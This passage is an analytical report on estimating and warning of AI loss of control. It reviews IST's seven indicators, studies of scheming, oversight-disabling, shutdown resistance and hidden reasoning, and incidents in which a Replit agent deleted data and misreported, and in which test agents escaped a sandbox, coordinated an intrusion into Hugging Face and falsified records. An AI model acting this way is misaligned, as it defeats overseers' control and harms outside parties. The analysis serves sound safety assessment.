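Stix and colleagues do not estimate the likelihood of any particular scenario, but they think society is highly likely to face a threat of loss of control at some point. They expect AI systems to keep improving, and they expect commercial and strategic pressures to push these systems into higher-stakes work with wider access. Unless people manage these pressures well, society will probably reach what Stix and colleagues call a "state of vulnerability". In this state, advanced AI systems have, or could get for themselves, everything needed to cause a loss of control except a catalyst.

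The catalyst could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", a fault unrelated to the system's goals. It is hard to guarantee that no such fault will occur, so the danger would remain even if researchers solved misalignment.

The argument relies heavily on the word "eventually". If a catalyst has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of control each year, the chance of at least one is 10 per cent over a decade, 63 per cent over a century and 95 per cent over three centuries. With any constant yearly risk, however small, the cumulative chance approaches certainty over time. If the risk instead began at 1 per cent a year and halved every decade, the total would never exceed about 18 per cent. The conclusion therefore requires that safeguards fail to improve quickly enough. Stix and colleagues recommend strict monitoring, limits on what systems can do and emergency plans so that society can hold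 the vulnerability in "perennial suspension".

The premises about progress and pressure are plausible, and the Pentagon's stated preference for speed over perfect alignment is an example of the pressure. The state of vulnerability is harder to test because it includes systems that *could* acquire enough access. Whether a system could do so depends on its capabilities, and Stix and colleagues say researchers do not yet understand well how capabilities contribute to loss of control.

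The premise about malfunctions is true of faults in general, but the argument depends on faults that leave a system working well enough to resist or outrun every correction. Many faults instead make a system stop or produce nonsense, and people can then switch it off. The faults the argument depends on are presumably much rarer, and nobody knows by how much. Someone who accepts that faults are inevitable can still reject the conclusion by arguing that people would contain them, as in the last row of the pharmacy company's table.

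The argument's conclusion is also a *threat* of loss of control at some unspecified time. That is a good reason to keep the ability to withdraw an AI system's access, but an official cannot derive a probability from it for next year's budget.

### Expert probabilities and company ratings

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. In the IST survey, the middle half of security professionals' estimates ranged from 15 to 75 per cent.

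Surveys on the likelihood of loss of control would be more useful if they asked about each step separately, because a range of overall estimates does not show what respondents disagree about. Suppose two respondents both think there is a 75 per cent chance that an AI system will seriously try to escape control and get past its first safeguards. One thinks people would fail to contain it one time in five and answers 15 per cent. The other thinks they would always fail and answers 75 per cent. Since they disagree only about containment, evidence on that step could persuade either of them, while more evidence about AI systems' motives would not bring their estimates closer together.

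Expertise in a subject does not guarantee skill with probabilities. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. Some consistently did, while others hardly did at all. One expert's estimate for a factor was a third of its level without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Assessors should therefore ask experts for their reasons as well as their numbers.

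Developers tend to express likelihood in words. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Huang and colleagues note that Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, consider in their risk reports whether a system has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm at the same time. Under this approach, a developer can accept that a model is highly capable and still rate the risk as low if it finds little sign of a harmful motive and has strong safeguards.

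That reasoning has the same weakness as the pharmacy company's multiplication. Evidence about motive and means may come from the same tests. If a model recognises those tests and adjusts its behaviour, both findings could be wrong at once, so they would not be independent reasons for confidence.

The words also don't show how much the risk has changed. A move from "very low" to "low" shows that the developer thinks the risk has grown, but it could mean a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000, or from one in 1,000 to one in 50. A developer unwilling to publish a precise figure could give a range, like those of Wisakanto and colleagues, and state the event and period it covers. Outsiders could then check the rating against the number of deployments and the incidents that follow.

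## Choosing and testing warning signs

Nobody can yet give a reliable probability for loss of control, but assessors can watch for signs that it is becoming more likely. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose doing this with Indications and Warning, a method that US intelligence analysts developed after the Second World War to detect preparations for an attack. Analysts name the threat, list the behaviour that would come before it, look for evidence of that behaviour and link what they find to a response.

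### How the method works

*The Monitoring of War Indicators* (Patton, 1959) describes the American system for early warning of a Soviet attack. It defines an indicator as a major action that the Soviets "must take before they are ready for hostilities", and an indication as evidence that they were taking or had already taken that action.

Analysts grouped the indicators into four stages. The earliest covered long-term work on military capabilities, which a country might do without intending to fight. The latest covered actions so urgent and costly that they suggested a commitment to war. Other lists covered small clues that embassy staff in Moscow might notice, such as closed subway stations and fire engines missing from their usual places. These could support a suspicion that civil defence preparations were under way.

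Analysts could rarely draw a firm conclusion from one sign, so when they found a major indicator, they told people in the field which others to look for. Their warnings to the government could then become stronger, from general unease, to a warning that war might be close if certain other things happened, to a conviction that an attack was coming. A committee of senior officers from the main agencies agreed on the conclusions, and Patton thought this helped prevent false alarms. He was wary of proposals for a machine that would add up weighted signs and report a "temperature", because both the information and the weights were so uncertain.

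The method later spread to computer security. *Applying Indications and Warning Frameworks to Cyber Incidents* (Lilly, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) adapted it because governments and NATO agencies were mostly reacting to attacks after they happened. The paper tested its version on a phishing campaign that the Russian group APT29 ran against US agencies, think tanks and businesses in November 2018. Studying a past attack shows how to apply the method, but not how often the same signs appear without an attack. *Operationalizing Cyberspace as a Military Domain* (Ablon, Binnendijk and colleagues, 2019) includes deciding which assets are essential as part of the work. INSA (2018), a US intelligence and security association, warned that many organisations focus too narrowly on threats and techniques they already know.

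The pharmacy software company could apply the method to its coding agent. The threat is that the agent changes the live ordering system and staff cannot stop it within 24 hours. The indicators might include using a password nobody gave it, switching off its own logs and making false reports about its work. To collect indications, the company would need access records that the agent cannot alter. If the company confirmed that the agent had used a forbidden password, it might cancel every password the agent could reach, before anyone knows why it happened.

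Published work on loss of control covers this last step least. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave practical safeguards to later publications. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* links three classes of severity to responses, but it focuses on what to do once a system is already operating outside human control. A company has to write its own rules for how to respond when a warning sign, such as an odd log entry, appears before an emergency.

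### The seven indicators

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues drew their indicators from trends at leading AI companies, products in use, working group meetings and crisis exercises. For each indicator, the table adds an ordinary explanation that an assessor would have to rule out.

| Indicator | What it means | What would count as seeing it | An ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned | Missing or inconsistent reasoning, invented justifications, good behaviour in tests but not in use | The written reasoning was never an accurate record of how the model reached its answer |
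| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight | Behaviour that changes with how easily a person can be influenced | Harmless adjustment to a user's tastes |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs, by misstatement or omission | Answers that differ between tests and real use, or mislead different kinds of user | Guessing when the model does not know |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Hidden errors, resistance to deactivation, a return to old behaviour after an update | Carrying on with an assigned task |
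| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeking outside resources beyond its limits | Unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions, attempts to take data out | Badly configured permissions |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing an unintended goal that worked in training | Success in training but harmful results in new situations, or following the letter of a task while defeating its purpose | Lack of skill in the new situation |
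| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment over time | Unlogged changes to the model, or slow shifts in truthfulness and compliance with safety rules | An update the developer made on purpose |

The indicators overlap because some describe causes, some describe means and some describe acts. An agent that learned the wrong goal in training (goal misgeneralisation) might lie to an engineer (deception) to get a password (unauthorised resource acquisition). If it hid the goal throughout, it would also be scheming. Counting each indicator separately would make this look like four pieces of evidence, but an assessor can describe it as one event with a cause, a means and a result.

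Some of the definitions also overlap. Scheming and self-preservation both cover attempts to preserve goals across updates. Manipulation includes influencing people to gain access or resources, and resource acquisition includes recruiting people through manipulation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify concealed reasoning as self-preservation, although their definition of scheming mentions concealing reasoning steps. They do draw one clear boundary, between acquiring outside resources and self-modification, which they count as drift.

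### From an adversary to a computer program

Patton wanted warning analysts to assume, as a working hypothesis, that the Soviet Union was looking for a good moment to attack. *Watchman for All Seasons*, an article on the CIA's website, also describes warning work as steadily contemplating "ominous cases". Starting with the worst case made sense because Soviet leaders could decide to attack, and overlooking their preparations could have been disastrous.

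People disagree about whether AI systems have any intention to escape human control. If assessors assume from the start that a model is trying to escape, they can interpret a false answer as deception and a true one as an attempt to win their trust, so no result would count against the assumption. They can avoid this by recording what the system did, which constraint it crossed and whether people could correct it before considering why it happened.

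The definition of an indicator is also weaker for AI. Patton's indicators were actions the enemy "must take", while those of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are behaviours that "could signal" progress towards loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Something Mysterious Is Happening*, a commentary by one of the same researchers, adds the condition "if observed consistently". An army cannot invade without moving troops, so their absence from the border is some reassurance, but nobody has identified a step that every loss of control must include. A software fault could cause loss of control without any of the seven signs appearing first.

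Judging commitment by the effort an action takes is also harder with a model than with a government. Moving bombers to forward bases is expensive, so a government is unlikely to do it casually. But a model can easily write that it wants to survive, perhaps because its training data contain many stories about machines that do. A long series of actions against a constraint, each interfering with the assigned task, is better evidence of a persistent goal than a dramatic sentence.

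AI researchers can run controlled experiments, which Patton's analysts could not do with the Cold War. They can give a model the same task a hundred times, change one instruction and see whether the behaviour disappears. But the model may detect the test. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite 2025 work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that found models acted covertly less often when they recognised an evaluation than when they did not.

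Even good lists of warning signs go out of date. Patton admitted that his colleagues had no satisfactory indicators for missiles and would need more experience with American missiles before they could develop any. AI developers have a similar problem with each new model, because a sign that revealed trouble in the previous model may be absent or common in the next.

### What a sign is worth

A warning sign is useful if it appears much more often in dangerous systems than in harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of AI agents would become impossible to correct within a year if companies used them widely, and that a sign appears in 90 per cent of those agents and 30 per cent of the others.

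Out of 10,000 agents, 100 are dangerous, and 90 of these show the sign. But so do 2,970 of the 9,900 harmless agents. Only 90 of the 3,060 agents with the sign are dangerous, which is about 3 per cent:

*P(dangerous, given the sign) = (0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.30) ≈ 0.03*

If the sign appears in only 3 per cent of harmless agents, there are 297 false alarms. Of the 387 agents with the sign, 90 (about 23 per cent) are dangerous. The sign appears in no more dangerous agents than before, but it is far more informative because it is now thirty times as common among dangerous agents as among harmless ones, instead of three times.

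Reducing false alarms can therefore help much more than catching the last few dangerous cases. If the first sign appeared in every dangerous agent instead of 90 per cent of them, the share of agents showing it that are dangerous would rise only from 2.9 to 3.3 per cent. Even at 23 per cent, most agents that show the sign are harmless. Cancelling a password may still be sensible at 3 per cent because it causes little disruption, but shutting down a hospital's ordering system would need better evidence.

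Concealment can make a warning sign useless. Suppose dangerous agents recognise the test and hide the sign nine times out of ten, so that it appears in 9 per cent of dangerous agents and still in 3 per cent of the others. The probability that an agent showing the sign is dangerous then falls from 23 per cent back to about 3 per cent. If the sign appeared in only 1 per cent of dangerous agents, seeing it would be evidence that an agent was harmless.

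Double counting has the opposite effect. Suppose one action fits three of the seven indicators, and each label is three times as common among dangerous agents. An assessor who treated the labels as independent evidence would multiply the three ratios and get a 21 per cent probability that the agent is dangerous. But if the labels always occur together, the second and third add no evidence, and the correct probability remains about 3 per cent.

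Developers can estimate how often a warning sign appears in harmless agents by running many ordinary tasks and investigating each alarm. They cannot do the same for agents that cause a catastrophic loss of control, because there are no confirmed cases. Researchers can train a model to pursue a hidden goal and measure how often the sign reveals it, but a model in a real case might hide its goal better or show different signs.

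US analysts tried to test their war indicators in a similar way. In *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner asked five experienced judges to assess 28 of the 123 indicators then in use. The judges scored each indicator against seven possible situations, including a surprise attack, a guerrilla war and a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. Scores ranged from +2, if the indicator was strong evidence for that situation, to −2, if it was strong evidence against it. An indicator with similar scores for two situations could not help analysts choose between them.

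Some disagreements between the judges disappeared once they agreed on definitions, which suggests that AI assessors should compare their definitions before their scores. But the study measured expert opinion and did not check the scores against what happened after the signs appeared. Ramsey and Boerner also suggested grouping indicators by how easily the other side could manipulate them. For AI, a model's account of its own behaviour would be among the easiest to manipulate, and a network record it could not access would be among the hardest.

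When an agent blocks its own shutdown, the action might show a tendency to stay running, a tendency to finish the task, or confusion over conflicting instructions. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers can change the test so that each predicts a different result.

| Change to the test | If the agent acts to stay running | If it acts to finish the task | If the instructions confused it |
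|---|---|---|---|
| State that shutdown takes priority over the task | It still resists | It may still resist | It stops resisting |
| Shut it down after the task is complete | It still resists | It allows the shutdown | It allows the shutdown |
| Say that it will never run again | It resists more | Little changes | Little changes |

### Checking the laboratory evidence

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe eleven groups of observations, most of them from experiments. They state that all seven indicators have appeared, but they assign no case to unauthorised resource acquisition. One example they use for other indicators arguably fits, because their definition includes recruiting help by manipulation. In a test before its release in 2023, GPT-4 falsely told a human worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to keep out bots.

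**Goal misgeneralisation** is the indicator with the clearest evidence. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided obstacles competently, so lack of skill does not explain the result. Getting the coin and going right had required the same behaviour in training, so the difference between the two goals showed only when the coin was moved.

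The experiment shows that the problem is real, but it gives little evidence of how common the problem is in current AI agents. The CoinRun agent was a small game-playing program, whereas IST limits its framework to general-purpose systems. IST also counts insecure code as goal misgeneralisation. A model may write such code because its training examples were insecure or because it lacks the skill to write secure code, and neither cause requires an unintended goal.

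**Manipulation.** In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded language models for users' approval. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behave appropriately towards the rest. Because the same model treated the two groups differently, the result supports manipulation as a warning sign better than a single manipulative answer would.

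But IST's summary leaves out that the users were simulated by other language models. The result also depended on training directly for user approval. It shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, not that a chatbot in public use has identified vulnerable people. Testers could miss such manipulation if they check only a small random sample of users. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of including none of them.

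**Scheming.** *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2024) reports tests of six models in simulated workplaces. The researchers gave the models a goal and, in most tests, told them to pursue it above everything else. The models then found information suggesting, for instance, that their developers wanted something different or planned to replace them. Five of the six schemed in at least one test.

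According to OpenAI's report on its model o1, the model tried to switch off oversight in 5 per cent of the relevant runs and to copy what it believed were its weights in 2 per cent. Once it had schemed, it kept up the deception in its answers to more than 85 per cent of follow-up questions.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that models "copied their own weights to external servers", but the files and servers were props, so no model escaped or copied itself. They also attribute the goal that Claude 3 Opus protected to its training, although the researchers who tested the model had supplied that goal in its instructions. The researchers' study is good evidence that the models could scheme when given a motive and an opportunity, as its title claims. It is weaker evidence that they tend to scheme, though some occasionally did so without being told to put the goal first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet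 also deliberately underperformed in some tests to remain helpful, a goal it did acquire in training.

**Self-preservation.** Palisade Research gave models a series of simple problems and then warned them that they were about to be shut down. In the initial trials, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Given that sample size, the true rate for that exact test was probably between 70 and 86 per cent, but this range does not apply to a test with different wording.

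Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, found that resistance to shutdown depended heavily on how clearly the instructions required the model to allow it and how strongly they suggested that the model's survival was at stake. Under certain conditions, some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of runs. Clearer instructions reduced the interference but did not eliminate it in every model, so confusion explains some of the behaviour but probably not all of it.

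IST classifies the result as self-preserving behaviour. That describes the action fairly, but a drive to finish the task could also explain it. The difference may not matter at first to someone who needs to switch off an agent, because the off switch has failed either way. It does matter when choosing a fix, since a better instruction might resolve a conflict between the task and the shutdown but would be a poor safeguard against a model that consistently acted to stay running.

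**Concealed reasoning.** IST's reading of the evidence (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) is too strong here. It cites *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025), which found that models had difficulty hiding bad behaviour when the task was hard enough to require a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The models needed substantial help to hide it. IST mentions this help but concludes that such evasion "fundamentally undermines" efforts to understand models.

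Another of IST's sources does show that models leave things out of their written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models hints to the answers and checked whether their reasoning acknowledged using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so only about a quarter of the time, so an overseer should not treat the reasoning as complete. IST interprets such omissions as attempts to avoid detection, but omission alone does not show that intent.

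The evidence for **drift** as an indicator is the weakest. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent. But the share of sensitive questions it answered also fell, from 21 to 5 per cent, which suggests that it had become more cautious. GPT-3.5 answered more of these questions, rising from 2 to 8 per cent.

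Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say this research found that models trained for safety may gradually lose their alignment over repeated deployment or through user feedback. The study tested neither process. It compared two model versions that OpenAI had released, so the changes it found could have come from deliberate updates. The result is still a good reason to repeat safety tests after every update.

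### Newer results and the signs worth collecting

The 2022–2024 experiments used models that are no longer current, so their rates are of historical interest. The 2026 study by Huang and colleagues scored 13 newer models and came closer to testing whether warning signs predict trouble, though only in simulated cases. No comparable study has tested IST's list.

An assessor should record the constraints in force along with the behaviour, since the restored-constraint experiment in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) suggests that the two are closely linked. The 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues is a better guide to the overall strength of the evidence than a count of the indicators that have been observed at least once.

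The pharmacy company could choose warning signs for its coding agent by how easily the agent could fake or hide them and whether staff can measure how often the signs raise false alarms.

| Sign | Could the agent fake or hide it? | How to measure false alarms | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses a password nobody issued to it | With difficulty, if the records are outside its reach | Leave decoy passwords that open nothing, run ordinary tasks and investigate each use | Cancel the password and search for others |
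| It stops or alters its logs | With difficulty, if a separate system keeps a copy | Count interruptions caused by ordinary faults | Pause the agent until the logs work |
| It reports something untrue about its work | Easily, if staff rely on its account | Compare a random sample of reports with the records | Check its other recent reports |
| It writes that it does not want staff to switch it off | Very easily | Count such statements in harmless conversations | Keep the text and test whether its actions match |

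The last sign is the most alarming to read but probably the least informative. The company could reasonably give it less attention than an unexplained use of a password, even if the agent wrote nothing unusual at the time.

All seven of IST's indicators concern the AI system, so they could miss a passive loss of control. The company also needs a warning sign for that, such as nobody having opened the agent's logs for two weeks. Staff can measure this exactly, and the agent cannot easily fake it if a separate system records who reads the logs. The company could respond by automatically pausing the agent until someone has reviewed its work.

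## Setting a warning level from real incidents

A company that catches its coding agent using a forbidden password can cancel the password without deciding how worried everyone else should be, but governments and industry bodies have to make that decision. To help them, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a colour-coded scale that summarises the indications seen so far, much as Britain's terrorism threat levels do for the danger of an attack.

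### IST's scale from 0 to 5

In the table, "production" means real use, not research or testing. The last column gives the words or punctuation that join the conditions in IST's original figure.

| Level | Conditions | How the figure joins them |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Baseline (white) | Normal operation, with no indications in research, testing or production | Only one condition |
| 1, Low (green) | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations; indicators may appear in adversarial tests or academic studies but not in real use | "And/or" |
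| 2, Medium (yellow) | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated production incidents; behaviours that appear in deployment but remain sporadic | "And/or" |
| 3, High (orange) | Multiple production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; indicators that become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated | "And/or" |
| 4, Severe (red) | (a) Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm. (b) Systems able to operate autonomously outside their intended limits, with behaviour that actively undermines safety mechanisms | Only semicolons within (a); "and/or" between (a) and (b) |
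| 5, Emergency (black) | (a) Fundamentally compromised controls, ineffective corrective measures and harm at scale. (b) A system that has acted on its own towards misaligned goals, with effects that spread through connected systems or critical infrastructure | "And" within (a); "and/or" between (a) and (b) |

The level can rise because indications appear in real use as well as in the laboratory, because they become more common, or because one case is worse than earlier ones. These changes can happen separately. For example, a system could do terrible damage the first time anyone uses it, and a fault shared by thousands of chatbots might be harmless.

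Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the paper, gave a simpler rule in an interview that the Institute for Security and Technology published the same month. She said the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. A note on the figure similarly describes a threshold above which people cannot restore systems to a safe state "without destructive measures". But the listed conditions for Level 4 don't include reversibility, so an assessor who uses the list could reach a different answer from one who uses Verma's rule.

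Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level applies today because they consider it beyond the scope of their research. But their own evidence supports at least Level 2, because they describe several studies of scheming and an incident in a working product, and either the studies or the incident would be enough.

They also have three reservations about this kind of warning. Future systems may escape control by routes nobody has foreseen. Companies may already be using the systems concerned on a large scale by the time the world reaches Level 4. And because AI systems act faster than people can respond, even a correct warning might come too late for containment. All three are reasons to distrust a low reading in particular. Level 1 could mean that AI systems are behaving well or that nobody is checking, and the scale does not distinguish between the two.

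### One deleted database, three possible levels

In the 2025 Replit accident, an AI agent deleted a database, invented users and gave a false report about the rollback. The case shows that the warning level depends heavily on how the conditions are combined. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the event as isolated and quickly contained, which matches the wording of Level 2 almost exactly.

They also find signs of deception and self-preservation in it. Two indicators in the same system are enough for Level 3, because the conditions for that level are joined by "and/or" and meeting any one of them is sufficient.

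Level 4 is nearly as easy to justify. IST adds scheming to the list of indicators, bringing the total to three. It says that the agent concealed its mistake, and the lost data and delayed recovery are measurable harm. The accident therefore meets all but one of the four conditions in part (a), the exception being the one about widespread incidents.

It is unclear whether meeting three of the four conditions is enough for Level 4, because they are separated by semicolons with no "and". The paper's executive summary repeats the list in the same form. Part (a) of Level 5, by contrast, includes an "and", which shows that all its conditions must hold. If any single condition is enough for Level 4, an agent that wastes an afternoon's work at one company would raise the global warning level to "Severe". If all four must hold, an agent that hides its actions and kills people would not meet part (a)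 until such incidents became widespread. IST probably intended neither result. Under Verma's test, the accident stays below Level 4 because people discovered the false report and recovered.

The count of three indicators is also weakly supported. IST discusses the Replit accident together with an older test, in which GPT-4 lied to a worker about being a robot, and applies the terms deception, self-preservation and scheming to the combined "behavioral pattern". For Replit alone, all three depend on the same invented records and false report, so an assessor who counted the same act only once would have one indicator.

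Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that the agent knew people would intervene if they saw the error and "actively worked to prevent that intervention". This is a claim about the agent's purpose, which a list of its actions cannot establish. The agent may not have known whether a rollback was possible and guessed. IST itself cites research showing that language models guess when they are uncertain because the usual tests reward confident answers. The 4,000 invented users are harder to explain as a guess, but an agent trying to get broken software to pass its checks might fill an empty database with sample data without considering who would read it.

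Replit could test these explanations. If a fresh copy of the agent, with no mistake to hide, also says that rollback is impossible, ignorance explains the answer. If the copy answers correctly until it has deleted something, deception becomes much more likely. Replit could also check the logs to see whether the agent invented records before or after anyone asked it a question, since the two cases need different explanations.

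Until someone does this, "false report to the operator" is a better description than "deception", because it is accurate whatever the cause and identifies what delayed the recovery. Under that description, the accident is an isolated production incident at Level 2.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-documented incident of 2026 was much larger. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

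OpenAI had authorised the agents to attack specific software it had set up as targets in a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. But each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. The agents had no permission to use the internet freely and could obtain software only through an internal package service.

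Some of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
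|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left each other messages during training and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team noticed both in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package service | Staff investigated an alert, found the message board and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Staff took it offline, cancelled credentials, added restrictions and resumed testing |
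| 8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI followed up an alert, stopped the test and connected it with the intrusion |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the family of models, including a copy it found on 29 July |

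METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in July. About 700 of them joined the attack to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

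Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring used a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise, and the combination of signals revealed the attack. The company didn't know whose AI was responsible. It announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data were affected.

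The time that correction took depends on which event it is measured from. Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its own systems about two days after it began. OpenAI stopped the test 12 days after the agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, and stopped all training and use of the main model five days later. Measured from 26 May, when agents first got round the internet restrictions through the package service, OpenAI took almost eight weeks to stop the test.

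People saw part of the problem in late May and again on 27 June but did not treat it as a reason to stop, and most of those eight weeks were not spent looking for it. Other staff had already found the message board, but the leaders who handled the failure of 5 July did not know about it or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on, and the company accepts that some should have led to an earlier response.

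The harm was real but limited. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users rely on. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or services. Both companies had to rebuild the computers the agents had taken over.

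Those figures come from the two companies, while METR's investigators examined the agents' behaviour. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and read about 1,300 transcripts, largely using AI tools that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR states that nothing important was removed without disclosure. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models. Its investigation did not cover the origins of the behaviour in training or the quality of OpenAI's response. Its account is strong evidence of what the agents did and wrote, but much weaker evidence on whether the same thing could happen again.

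### From Level 1 to Level 5

Level 1 is hard to defend as a rating for the intrusion, because the agents broke into machines that another company used daily. A strict reader could still choose it, because the model mainly responsible was never meant for release and the agents were taking part in an evaluation, so the indications arguably came from a research environment. IST's scale doesn't specify whether "production" refers to the AI system's own setting or to the systems it affects.

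Level 3 fits better. One of its conditions is that indicators become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated, and hundreds of agents dividing up an attack are clearly coordinated.

For Level 4, an assessor has to count indicators. The stolen credentials clearly show unauthorised resource acquisition. Manipulation also fits, since IST's definition includes working with other AI systems to gain access, and METR found agents acting as "recruiters" that pressured others to run risky experiments for the group. Pursuing a passing score instead of a genuine solution is close to IST's description of goal misgeneralisation. None of these three indicators relies on a claim about hidden motives.

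Self-preservation is a poor fit, though. Many agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task or end their own run, because the others would learn from the result.

The evidence on concealment is mixed. About 7 per cent of the agents whose transcripts METR checked had falsified part of the record of their actions, all in small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents wrote in their reasoning about fooling the automated scorer, never about fooling people. IST asks for "strategic concealment" but doesn't say from whom. An assessor who cares about motive might not count these trials, but the same technique would mislead a person reading the transcript just as well. METR also warns that it may have missed subtler falsification.

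On the loosest reading, the intrusion reaches Level 5, "Emergency". Part (b) of that level requires a system that has pursued misaligned goals on its own, with effects that spread from one connected system to another. The agents acted for days without human direction, and what they learned in OpenAI's network helped them get into Hugging Face's. But Level 5 is clearly too high for an intrusion that one company stopped in two days and the other ended by shutting down the models. Part (b) should also require a minimum amount of harm or a failure of correction, as part (a) does.

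| | Strict reading | Loose reading | Best supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Verma's question about reversibility does not settle the second case. People regained control of all the systems, but they did so by rebuilding them, which is arguably a destructive measure. They could not take back the copied data.

An assessor's answer would also have changed as the facts emerged. On 16 July, Hugging Face thought an attacker might be using a jailbroken or unrestricted model. That would have been misuse, and IST's scale would not have applied. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own test was responsible. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. METR's transcripts later showed agents recognising that the attack was out of scope and joining anyway. The damage at Hugging Face stayed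 the same throughout, so a level based on harm would have changed less than one based on motives.

### Leaked tests and ordinary use

The Replit agent was doing a customer's work with Replit's usual safeguards, whereas OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards on its agents and told them to hack. A member of the public is unlikely to encounter an agent set up that way. In a follow-up test, OpenAI found that restoring the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

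That is a large reduction, but the company measured it with its own test, designed after the event. A hundredfold fall would turn a rate of one in 100 into one in 10,000, which would still produce 100 cases in a million runs. The result also provides little evidence about agents that customers build themselves with different instructions. A leaked test is therefore good evidence of what a model can do and of how well the laboratory contains it, but poor evidence of how often a released product will misbehave.

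Tests that escape containment still belong on a warning scale because they harm outsiders. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic's models also crossed their boundaries during cybersecurity evaluations that summer, so the problem is not limited to one developer. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the intrusion "a major warning shot", a phrase OpenAI also uses for it, and possibly the last one people will get.

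The number of incidents depends on what an assessor counts. The intrusion is one incident if they count victims' reports, or about 700 if they count every participating agent. They could also count several incidents, because agents in unrelated research had already used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in late May, and on 19 July a different internal model reused access that earlier agents had left behind. IST does not give numbers for "isolated", "multiple" and "widespread", so each of these counts could support a different warning level.

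Counting separate causes would avoid much of this. The 700 agents shared a message board and copied one another, so the 700th adds almost nothing to the evidence from the first few. A similar failure at a second company with different models and software would add a great deal.

Public incident totals also depend on who discloses. If companies report twice as many incidents next year, agents may have become more dangerous, people may have used them twice as much, or more companies may have disclosed incidents. The totals need a denominator, such as hours of agent work, before they can show a trend.

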